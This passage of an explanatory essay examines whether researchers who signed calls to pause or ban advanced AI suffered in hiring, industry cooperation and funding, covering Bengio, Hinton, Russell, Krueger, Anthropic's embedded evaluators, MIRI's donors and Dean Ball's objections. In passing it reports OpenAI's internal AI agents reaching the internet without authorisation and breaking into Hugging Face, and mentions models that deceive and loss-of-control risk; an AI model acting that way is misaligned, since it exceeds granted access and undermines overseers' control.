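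Peer review is also where a signature should do the least harm, because the largest machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. A reviewer may guess who wrote a paper, or may have seen an earlier version online, but often won't know whether its author has signed anything. Hiring committees and workshop organisers always know whom they are considering. If signing calls for a halt damages academic careers, the damage should be easier to find in jobs and invitations than in acceptance rates.

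### Four professors who signed

Bengio had the most reputation to lose, though his job was the least at risk. When he signed the pause letter, he had already won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In November 2023, less than eight months after the letter, the British government chose him to lead what became the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by about 30 countries. In 2025 he was one of seven winners of the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

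Bengio then signed the Superintelligence Statement, as did Hinton, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Bengio again kept official roles afterwards. He is on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) with Russell and Tegmark, whose institute organised both calls. Other members include Andrew Yao, who, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers contributed to the document.

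So the organisers of a major scientific meeting on AI safety were willing to work with people who had asked for a halt. But most people who attend that meeting already think safety is important. The appointments show that Bengio kept his standing with governments and other safety researchers. They are weaker evidence of what a professor of computer vision who has never been to such a meeting would think of him.

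LeCun shared the Turing Award and the 2025 engineering prize with Bengio and Hinton, but he thinks the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, as Field notes, and he has often ridiculed such fears in public. If signing had badly damaged Bengio's reputation among the people who award prizes, they might have honored LeCun more than Bengio. They did not, although they were rewarding work that all three had done long before the letters, and comparing two careers can't reveal a small effect.

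LeCun argued publicly with Bengio and Russell about instrumental convergence in 2019, more than three years before the pause letter, so the letters did not cause their disagreement. Someone who looked only at LeCun's attacks after 2023 might think the calls for a halt had caused it.

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, a year before he signed the call for a prohibition. He did not sign the pause letter, but he signed the extinction statement in May 2023, when he had recently left Google, as WHYY's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* reported. The prize therefore shows at most that a public warning about extinction did not put off the committee. It fits the view that researchers should state the risk and leave the remedy to others at least as well as it fits the view that calls for a ban do not harm their standing.

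Hinton also protected himself by leaving Google. He said that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. He was 75 and his reputation was secure, so he risked little by leaving. Since then he has been among the scientists most closely associated with such warnings, including the one that signatories and company scientists published together in September 2026. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) covered that warning.

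Russell had been warning about advanced AI for years before 2023, so colleagues who objected had already had time to think less of him. He signed the pause letter and later the Superintelligence Statement. In between, he helped organise the AAAI report that included the survey of 475 people, and Live Science quoted him on whether AI was a bubble, a question about the whole field. The AAAI evidently did not think his signature disqualified him from helping to describe the field's future. When Field chose arguments to show his respondents, he used a passage by Russell as the one from a "highly esteemed expert".

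Krueger's case is the most informative of the four because he was the least established. In 2023 he was an assistant professor at Cambridge and had not won a Turing Award. He has since moved to the University of Montreal and Mila. Colleagues still cooperate with him, since leading researchers at universities and frontier developers agreed to take part in interviews he ran with Field and Douglas.

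Even so, Bengio founded Mila, and support for a halt would probably do a candidate less harm at few other institutes. Krueger's move shows that an academic who supports a halt can find a good job. To learn how much his views limited his choices, we would need to know which other universities considered him and what their hiring committees said.

### Why a junior researcher may fare worse

None of the four needed strangers' approval as much as a postdoc does. A famous professor can survive the contempt of half the field if a government, a prize committee or a few good students still value his work. A postdoc looking for her first permanent job has to satisfy a small group of people who may never have met her, and an objection from one of them may be enough to keep her from getting it.

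If one professor in ten would try to block a candidate for signing a call for a ban, a hiring committee of six professors drawn at random would have about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one who would. If the hostile share is one in 50, the chance falls to about 11%. Committees don't usually give every member a veto, so the candidate's real chance of being blocked would be lower. But even if a survey found that 90% of academics had no objection to signatories, signing could still hurt a junior academic's chances of being hired.

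She also needs only one offer, and in the first case about half of the committees would have nobody who wanted to block her. Some of the professors who hire are signatories themselves, so a student who wants to work with Bengio, Russell or Krueger has little reason to hide her signature, and it might even help. Signing may therefore steer junior researchers towards a few friendly groups and away from departments where they could have introduced safety research to people who know nothing about it. An investigator who counted only jobs would find no harm, because these researchers would still be employed.

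A junior researcher also depends on her supervisor, who writes her references and introduces her to others in the field. If she has signed a call for a halt and he dislikes such calls, he could write a slightly less enthusiastic reference, which she would never see. If he has signed one himself, other professors may assume that she agrees with him, and his reputation may then hurt or help her even if she has signed nothing.

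All this makes junior researchers' own accounts valuable, but they are hard to interpret because most applicants for academic jobs fail and few learn why. The record should also include researchers who decided not to sign. A postdoc who stayed silent and got the job may believe her silence saved her career, even if nobody on the hiring committee would have cared had she signed.

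## How frontier developers have treated advocates of a halt

Frontier developers leave a better record than hiring committees, which rarely explain why they turned someone down, because the developers' leaders publish essays, sign statements and announce which outsiders may study their models. Alexander expected these companies to stop cooperating with safety researchers who campaigned against them. By the autumn of 2026 several company heads were calling for slower progress themselves, but a chief executive can want to slow down and still refuse to work with people who tell the company to stop.

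### Anthropic and effective altruism

In 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many early funders of AI safety research came from it. Amodei said she was no expert on the subject, did not identify with the term and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization".

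Critics found this hard to believe. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give part of one's income to charity, and Askell was the 67th. Karnofsky, who is Daniela Amodei's husband and cofounded one of effective altruism's best-known grantmakers, had joined Anthropic that January. The couple's 2017 wedding website described them as "excited about effective altruism". The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can, in theory, exercise a lot of control over the company.

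One Anthropic employee, who identified as an effective altruist, thought the quotes were misleading but sympathised with the people quoted, since a journalist can make almost anyone look bad by looking for their most damning remarks. The employee also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with effective altruism.

Effective altruism is not a campaign for a ban, and many of its members build AI. Anthropic also had another reason to distance itself from the movement: Sam Bankman-Fried, once one of the movement's biggest donors and an early investor in Anthropic, had gone to prison for fraud. Still, the interview suggests that Anthropic's leaders thought an association with effective altruism could hurt them, even though many people at the company worry about AI. They would probably be no more welcoming to a group that wants to outlaw the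 company's main project.

Anthropic hired Karnofsky after he had publicly favoured a worldwide pause, which suggests that holding this view does not always count against an applicant. But he had declined to campaign for a pause, and he is married to Anthropic's president, so his case is weak evidence of how the company would treat other advocates.

### More than a thousand signatures

Few employees of frontier developers signed the Superintelligence Statement, which called for a prohibition. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it when it came out. Nine months later, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures within about a day, and Nolan soon reported more than 1,200.

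The second list included many of the people who run the companies' research. Dario Amodei signed, as did his cofounders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

With those names on the list, an ordinary employee took little risk by adding hers. An Anthropic engineer who signed in July 2026 was agreeing with her chief executive, whereas an engineer who signed in October 2025 was asking governments to forbid something her employer might soon try to build. Fear of employers may therefore explain some of the difference between the two signatures in October and the 1,200 in July. But the texts also asked for different things, and the models had improved a lot in between. Peter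 Wildeford's impression that the July signatories did not want a pause suggests that many would have refused to sign the October statement even in secret. An anonymous survey that showed employees both texts could distinguish those who were afraid to sign the October statement from those who disagreed with it.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Supporters of open calls say a public list can do something similar. But Schulman wanted common knowledge of a need to coordinate, and 1,200 people could learn that they all want a way to slow or stop AI development while each still believes that nobody wants to use it.

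### Slower, but not stopped

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments to seek whatever coordination with authoritarian governments they could verify.

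He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive or manipulate people in any significant way, so studying them to solve alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

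Like Carlsmith, Amodei judged a delay by what researchers could do with it. That is reasonable, but it is not a sufficient objection to the pause letter. The signatories wanted companies to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which people can do without a model capable of deceiving them. Amodei was now asking for shared rules himself. In January he had criticized the language and evidence of people who demanded drastic action. His September criticism of the 2023 proposal's timing was milder, though he gave its supporters no credit for having been early.

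Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Musk had signed the pause letter, so this was less of a change for him. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, had written beside her signature in July that Hassabis was among the leaders who publicly supported having the ability to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "negative forces" were raising the subject, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

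At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, and it would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

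Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait. It had also delayed pretraining its next model (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data) by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

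He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, it will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop developing it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to Amodei's essay the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He called the essay a step in the right direction and commended Amodei for writing it, but he would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without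 losing.

He also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. In his group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of very rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

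These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland suspects the last one is slightly too low. If they are roughly right, Amodei was offering weeks or months to people who think safety requires years.

Frontier developers do pause training when they choose to. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its internal AI agents reached the internet without authorisation. A company head who opposes a general pause may therefore accept stopping in principle but object to somebody else deciding when, or to stopping while rivals continue.

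Slowing down is also easier to defend in public than stopping. In a Quinnipiac poll from September that Hendrix describes, 47% of American adults wanted companies to slow down until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 30% wanted them to stop. A CBS News poll the same month, with different wording, found 43% for slowing and 12% for stopping. Company heads who endorsed slowing down were taking the most popular position in both polls, so their endorsement is weak evidence that they had become friendlier to people who want a ban.

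By the autumn, an employee could say at work that AI was moving too fast, because her chief executive might have written the same thing. But if she said the company should stop, she would still be contradicting him.

### Writing a paper together

On 28 September more than 20 researchers published a joint warning that AI might soon automate the research that produces better AI. They feared an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress happen in months or less. They cited Anthropic's figures, which showed that the share of the company's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision had risen from 1% to 26% in five months.

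Bengio and Hinton, who had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence eleven months earlier, co-wrote GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* with a group that included Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The paper's summary recommends a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, safety requirements for continued development, the option to shut down high-stakes experiments and, if needed, international agreements to pace progress. According to Olson, the group also wanted ways to pause certain kinds of AI work.

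Scientists at frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote with Hinton and Bengio after both had signed public calls for a ban. Neither had withdrawn his signature or apologised for it. This is some of the best evidence against the prediction that developers stop cooperating with people who publicly call for a ban.

But few people could help such a paper as much as the two professors. The company scientists also wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers did not endorse it. The recommendations are much closer to Amodei's position than to the Superintelligence Statement, which suggests that the two professors gained a wider group of co-authors by asking for less.

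### Whom the companies let inside

Embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company with roughly the access of its own staff, is a more practical test of how developers treat advocates of a ban than a shared paper is. Developers that want to punish these advocates can do so quietly by choosing other evaluators.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Sizov (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian account. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it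 thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It had begun talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer. In November OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors, among them METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

None of these organisations is known for campaigning for a ban. The companies may avoid groups that do, but their selection criteria could also explain the pattern. Anthropic asks evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the company. Most campaign groups do not test models, so they would fail the first requirement whatever Anthropic thought of their politics. Some evaluators may also have kept quiet about a ban because they wanted access. A company's response to an application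 from a skilled testing group that publicly supports a ban would be more informative, but no such application is on record.

METR has at least shown that an evaluator can contradict the company that gives it access. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

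The same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them. This arrangement would hurt an evaluator with a poor reputation more than it hurts METR, because readers have to take what they cannot check on trust. If the evaluator supported a ban, sceptics might accept its findings only when it said a model was safe.

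METR had also just recruited one of Anthropic's critics. Joe Benton left the company's safety team at the end of August. Two weeks later he wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that AI companies were on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society and that he would soon join METR. Anthropic announced METR's access the following month.

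Anthropic was evidently willing to admit METR even though METR had hired Benton, a public critic. Benton wanted more transparency, stricter incident reporting and independent checks, and thought that merely holding progress at its current pace "could be a win", but he had not asked for a ban. Anthropic had by then promised several of the things he wanted, so admitting METR required less tolerance than admitting a group that wanted the company to stop training models.

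### Bengio asks company staff to leave

Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* in October, ten days after the paper he had written with Pachocki and Clark. He addressed it to the safety researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work.

He said he was not judging people who stayed, and granted that they had far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety teams were not doing enough to slow the race, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. The week before, he had briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, and Altman and Amodei had given speeches "very similar to mine". He complained that their companies did not act as though they believed the speeches.

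Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but he wrote that it lacked time "and people like you". His interest in recruiting doesn't make his argument wrong, but readers who worked at Anthropic could reasonably have taken it into account.

If many people took his advice, safety researchers outside the companies could lose some of the contacts who tell them what is going on inside. The companies would lose the employees most likely to argue for caution, which is roughly what Alexander feared in 2022. Embedded evaluation weakens this objection, since Benton could leave Anthropic and join an organisation that was about to get employee-like access to it. But METR has six places at Anthropic, which would not make up for the loss if whole safety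 teams resigned.

The appeal also makes the companies' behaviour harder to measure. If a developer had half as many supporters of a ban on its staff in 2028 as in 2026, the company might have pushed them out, or they might have followed Bengio's advice. Exit interviews might help to distinguish the two, although an employee who disagrees with her managers about whether the company should exist may say both that she was pushed out and that she left in protest.

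### Employees who speak out

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI said that it would not enforce the terms. The agreements covered criticism of any kind, so they are evidence of hostility to critics in general rather than to advocates of a pause in particular.

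In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Signing an open letter in favour of a ban does not count as such a report.

The employees who spoke most openly in 2026 are weak evidence of how a company treats dissent. Benton and Coxon had left Anthropic or were leaving when they published their criticisms, so the company could do little to penalize them. Hubinger was a senior employee when he warned of extinction, but his chief executive called for a slowdown that same week. Benton wrote that such fears "are not fringe views inside these companies", and if he is right, Hubinger was unlikely to seem odd for voicing them. The experience of the Anthropic employee who reported little penalty for backing a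 decades-long moratorium is more relevant.

People who suffered for supporting a ban may be harder to hear from, because an employee who believes she lost a promotion over her views has a reason to keep quiet while she hopes for the next one. The employees who signed the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025 would be better people to study, because they asked for a prohibition while working for companies it would bind. An investigator could compare their duties, pay and promotions over the following year with those of colleagues in similar jobs, but there are so few of these employees that one bad manager could change the result.

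## How funders and policy groups have responded

Donors do not sell AI, so they have less reason than a frontier developer to avoid people who want a ban. But some of the largest have invested in AI companies, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund much of AI safety research and both backed Anthropic in its first funding round. Donors may also fear that a campaign for a ban will embarrass them or the other groups they support. If many do, an organisation that starts campaigning for a halt will probably lose income. MIRI is the best organisation to examine, because it spent about two decades on technical research before it began campaigning for one.

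### MIRI's money before and after

Until about 2022, MIRI mainly tried to work out how someone could build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It then turned to warning people that the race to build such AI must stop, and announced the new strategy in 2024. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) described a communications team, a governance team and only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

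MIRI's income had fallen before it announced its new strategy. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a machine-written page that should be read with some caution, puts the peak at $25.6 million in 2021, followed by a decline. The new strategy probably did not cause that decline. The peak came in a boom year for cryptocurrency, and MIRI says that donors with crypto wealth have given heavily in booms. Gifts in 2020 and 2021 also left MIRI with so much money that it ran no fundraiser for six years. It planned one for 2024 but postponed it because it still had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024).

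When MIRI finally asked for money in December 2025, it did not know how donors felt about the change and said past funders might not support the new work. It had spent about $7.1 million that year, within its annual range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million since 2019. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and asked for $6 million more.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The total was 57% of the target, but the fundraiser was still MIRI's largest. Of the individual donors, 155 had given before and 195 were new. The returning donors supplied 62% of the money. In January an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million to make up the shortfall, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards.

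MIRI received $16.3 million in total, more than twice what it spent in 2025. Donors did not abandon it for demanding a halt, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the anonymous donor and Moskovitz supplied 89% of the money. Without Moskovitz's gift, MIRI would have raised less than a year's spending. MIRI reported how many of its old supporters gave again but not how many it had started with, so outsiders can't tell how many left.

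MIRI's donors were also paying it to campaign, so its accounts don't show how funders would treat a researcher who signed the Superintelligence Statement in her spare time and wants a grant to study deception in language models. A funder might pay MIRI to argue for a halt but still worry that her signature will make companies less willing to let her test their models.

### What the largest funder has said and done

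Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. The couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they cofounded. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to fund them.

In 2024 Good Ventures became more selective. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, it planned to leave several sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and by default to take on no new causes in the near term. Staff at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had hoped to explore whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund that work. In a comment on the update, Open Philanthropy called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially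 for work on global catastrophes.

The change led to an argument about reputation. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. A critic replied that the foundation had "strong reputation-adjacent opinions", and guessed that an organisation could lose a grant by criticising Moskovitz in public. The critic also estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced.

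Muehlhauser rejected that figure, particularly for his own team. He said the team had consistently found other donors for right-of-centre work and was short of good proposals, not money. He also shared a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticised frontier AI companies, but had to withdraw two names because his organisation had never funded them.

Neither of them was discussing calls for a ban, and the critic's claim about losing grants was a guess. Still, the dispute shows how a funder can discourage people without rejecting anyone. If applicants know that a donor avoids some subjects for reputational reasons, but not exactly which ones, cautious applicants will avoid any subject that might be included. A funder could later find no rejected advocates of a halt in its records and conclude that it had never penalised them.

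Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is good evidence that he does not rule out funding groups that want a halt. MIRI named him as the donor and did not mention Coefficient Giving, so the gift doesn't show what Coefficient Giving's staff would recommend.

In a personal post, Muehlhauser wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make that case "loudly and repeatedly", because a lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. He added that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years on things like export controls and government testing institutes. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work.

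Muehlhauser also disputed Yudkowsky's suspicion that people like him sound milder than Yudkowsky because they worry about what they can say in polite company. He answered that since 2010 he had thought, based on his own reasoning, that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He said he differed from Yudkowsky mainly on how confident anyone can be about a poorly understood technology. Grantmakers who turn down a group for being too certain may therefore disagree with its reasoning, even if the group assumes they are protecting their image.

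### Donors who favour restrictions

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund offered $1.6 million to MIRI, which openly supports a halt to advanced AI development, on condition that other donors gave the same amount. This gave other donors a reason to support MIRI too. Tallinn has described his approach as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, and has conceded that some criticism of it is fair.

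The Future of Life Institute makes grants and organises open letters. In a *Statement* by its president (Aguirre, 2026), the institute asked every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, to hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, beginning with recursive self-improvement.

With funders like these, support for a halt may affect where a researcher applies for money more than whether she gets any. But Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 were nearly seven times those of the next funder on Manifund's list. If she didn't apply there because she believed, rightly or wrongly, that her signature would count against her, the friendlier funders might not have enough money to make up the difference.

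Other donors have come to support appeals for a pause. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger explains why he and his wife signed the statement after not signing earlier ones. For several years they had funded work on the problem by philosophers and a laboratory that studies consciousness. They had hoped that the frontier developers would make more progress on alignment and that society would have time to prepare. Then, within about a month, they came to think that AI's capabilities had far outpaced anyone's preparations. Wenger wrote that "not speaking up clearly seems wrong at this point".

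He does not mention fear of embarrassment, either as a reason for waiting or as a drawback of signing. If his account is complete, and a researcher had asked him to support a pause a year earlier, he would have refused because he thought it was too soon. He would not necessarily have thought less of her. He also kept funding research rather than moving his money to campaigning. He and his wife gave more to the projects they already supported and planned to back research on building alignment into a model's earliest training, because they saw a pause as a way to give such projects time to work.

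### Where safety leaders want resources to go

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a private summit for leaders in the field answered a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Asked to choose up to three areas that should get significantly more resources, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

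This result is striking for a field that began with technical research, but it doesn't show support for a ban. Someone who wants more advocacy may have in mind a campaign for a modest transparency law. The survey had no separate category for a pause, though one respondent said they would have added one and given it much more.

The attendees agreed most strongly on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on it. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that AI itself takes over, though those who expected advanced AI soonest leaned towards spending more. A leader who fears dictatorship may be wary of a ban because governments would need considerable power to enforce it.

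Critics complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared the views of one section of the field. One critic estimated that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. Another listed MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning among the groups that such events might neglect, and an attendee thought that about half of the groups listed were decently represented. The survey may therefore understate how many safety researchers want a halt. It is better evidence of what people who run safety organisations and advise donors think, and they, at least, do not regard campaigning as a disreputable use of money.

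In papers for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money. If they are right, an experienced researcher should be able to find support even if one funder dislikes that she signed a call for a ban or pause. A beginner may have more trouble because beginners are easier to replace.

### Dean Ball's objection

The most detailed criticism of the Superintelligence Statement from a policy group came from Dean Ball, who had joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, after helping draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that there was a more than 80% chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years.

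Ball's first objection was that nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If a ban ends only when scientists agree that the technology is safe, somebody has to be allowed to build it during the ban. Ball expected the builder to be a group of governments, which already control armies and police. "This sounds to me like the worst possible way to build superintelligence," he wrote in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*.

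Ball raised further problems in a debate hosted by Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He said legislators would have to define superintelligence, and their definition might cover systems that people would want. He imagined an AI that had solved the open problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and become a better legal reasoner than any human. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the dangers Tegmark feared. He thought a law might in practice allow GPT-6 and then forbid GPT-7 because it seemed too scary. He also doubted that enough countries would cooperate.

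Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could require a company to convince independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably small, as drug makers already must, and let the company work out how. Ball answered that aviation regulators ask for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that it will never crash. He said nobody knows what the equivalent facts would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also feared that industries threatened by AI would use a licensing law to block useful products, perhaps by demanding proof that a model would not destroy jobs. But he conceded that lawsuits could not compensate people for the worst disasters, and that such risks are a classic reason for public policy.

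The debate brought Ball and Tegmark closer than the statement had. Ball said that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban, and he did not deny that something like a drug regulator might be needed. His point about a government monopoly is a serious objection to the published text, but it depends on someone having to keep building superintelligence while the ban lasts. People who are content to wait decades would not need an official laboratory to build it. Mowshowitz complained that Ball seemed to offer only a choice between building superintelligence as soon as possible and giving a global organisation unchecked power.

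Ball was much ruder in his essay *Invenit et Fecit*, where he compared the call for a ban to "defund the police" because he saw both as policies based on vague sentiment. He accused the drafters of mistaking complaint for work. He said his criticism had nothing to do with being for or against AI safety, which he had defended in the same newsletter a few days earlier. So the drafters lost some standing with him on policy, but he did not suggest that anyone should trust the signatories' research less.

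Ball gave detailed reasons for objecting to the statement that would apply whoever had signed it, though as a former Trump adviser he might have had reason to keep his distance for the sake of his reputation. In reply to Scott Alexander, who had defended the statement, Ball wrote that the condition about proving safety troubled him, and that he would have stayed silent if the text had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. Someone who merely wanted to avoid association with a ban would presumably have found a permanent one worse. Mowshowitz, however, suspects that Ball is mistaken about what he would have done.

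### What Ball wrote from OpenAI

Ball joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures on 6 July 2026, as he announced in *That Untravell'd World*. He told Axios that he wanted to help shape a new kind of institution (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks after he started, he signed Pacing the Frontier. He had in mind a temporary slowdown that would leave progress "still much faster than even today's rate", according to a post quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

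Ball's main worry remained the concentration of power. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argued that governments with automated armies, police and tax revenue might no longer need the consent of their people. He accepted that a small category of risks requires collective action, but wanted that action to be "as narrow and modest as possible". In *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, an interview with Berruezo (2026), he warned that a badly designed power to slow AI could become a tyrannical power grab. He still suggested slowing the growth of AI's intelligence for six to twelve months while researchers found better ways to monitor it.

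He had also become more openly alarmed. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted his warning that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". But he still had little patience for people who wanted a ban. In an essay quoted in *What if superintelligence is just weak?*, he accused them of arguing in a circle that superintelligence can do anything because it is superintelligence, and must therefore be banned.

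His opposition to a ban predates his new job, since he had published the same objection about government power nine months before he started. If the job or the events of 2026 changed his views, they made him more willing to support a slowdown.

### A plan to wait until 2040

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed alternative to an AI race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors proposed that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each could verify, which in their scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They stressed that they were recommending this future, not predicting it. Axios reported in *First look* that they wanted several companies in several countries to advance slowly and to publish almost everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

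The plan answers some of Ball's complaints about the Superintelligence Statement. It spells out a mechanism, and because companies would keep building more capable systems, researchers could study safety on real ones and the work would not all belong to a single government laboratory. But the plan still requires the cooperation between rival powers that Ball doubted, and its ten-year delay is at least ten times as long as the slowdown he suggested in September.

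Alexander had hoped that a short statement would get people working on the details, and in *Introducing Plan A* he welcomed the AI Futures Project's new proposal as a wish list and a positive vision. But the Superintelligence Statement can't have prompted the proposal, because the project had spent most of the previous year on the scenario and so began before the statement came out in October 2025.

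Critics scorned the authors despite the added detail. Semafor reported that supporters of faster AI development had dismissed the plan as the work of people with a "doomer" view of superintelligence, although Kokotajlo insisted that "we're not exactly de-growthers". A columnist who favours faster growth argued that one of the plan's main premises was so absurd that readers could reasonably reject all of it. Other critics thought the plan too timid and asked why governments willing to cooperate that closely would not dismantle the supply chain for AI chips.

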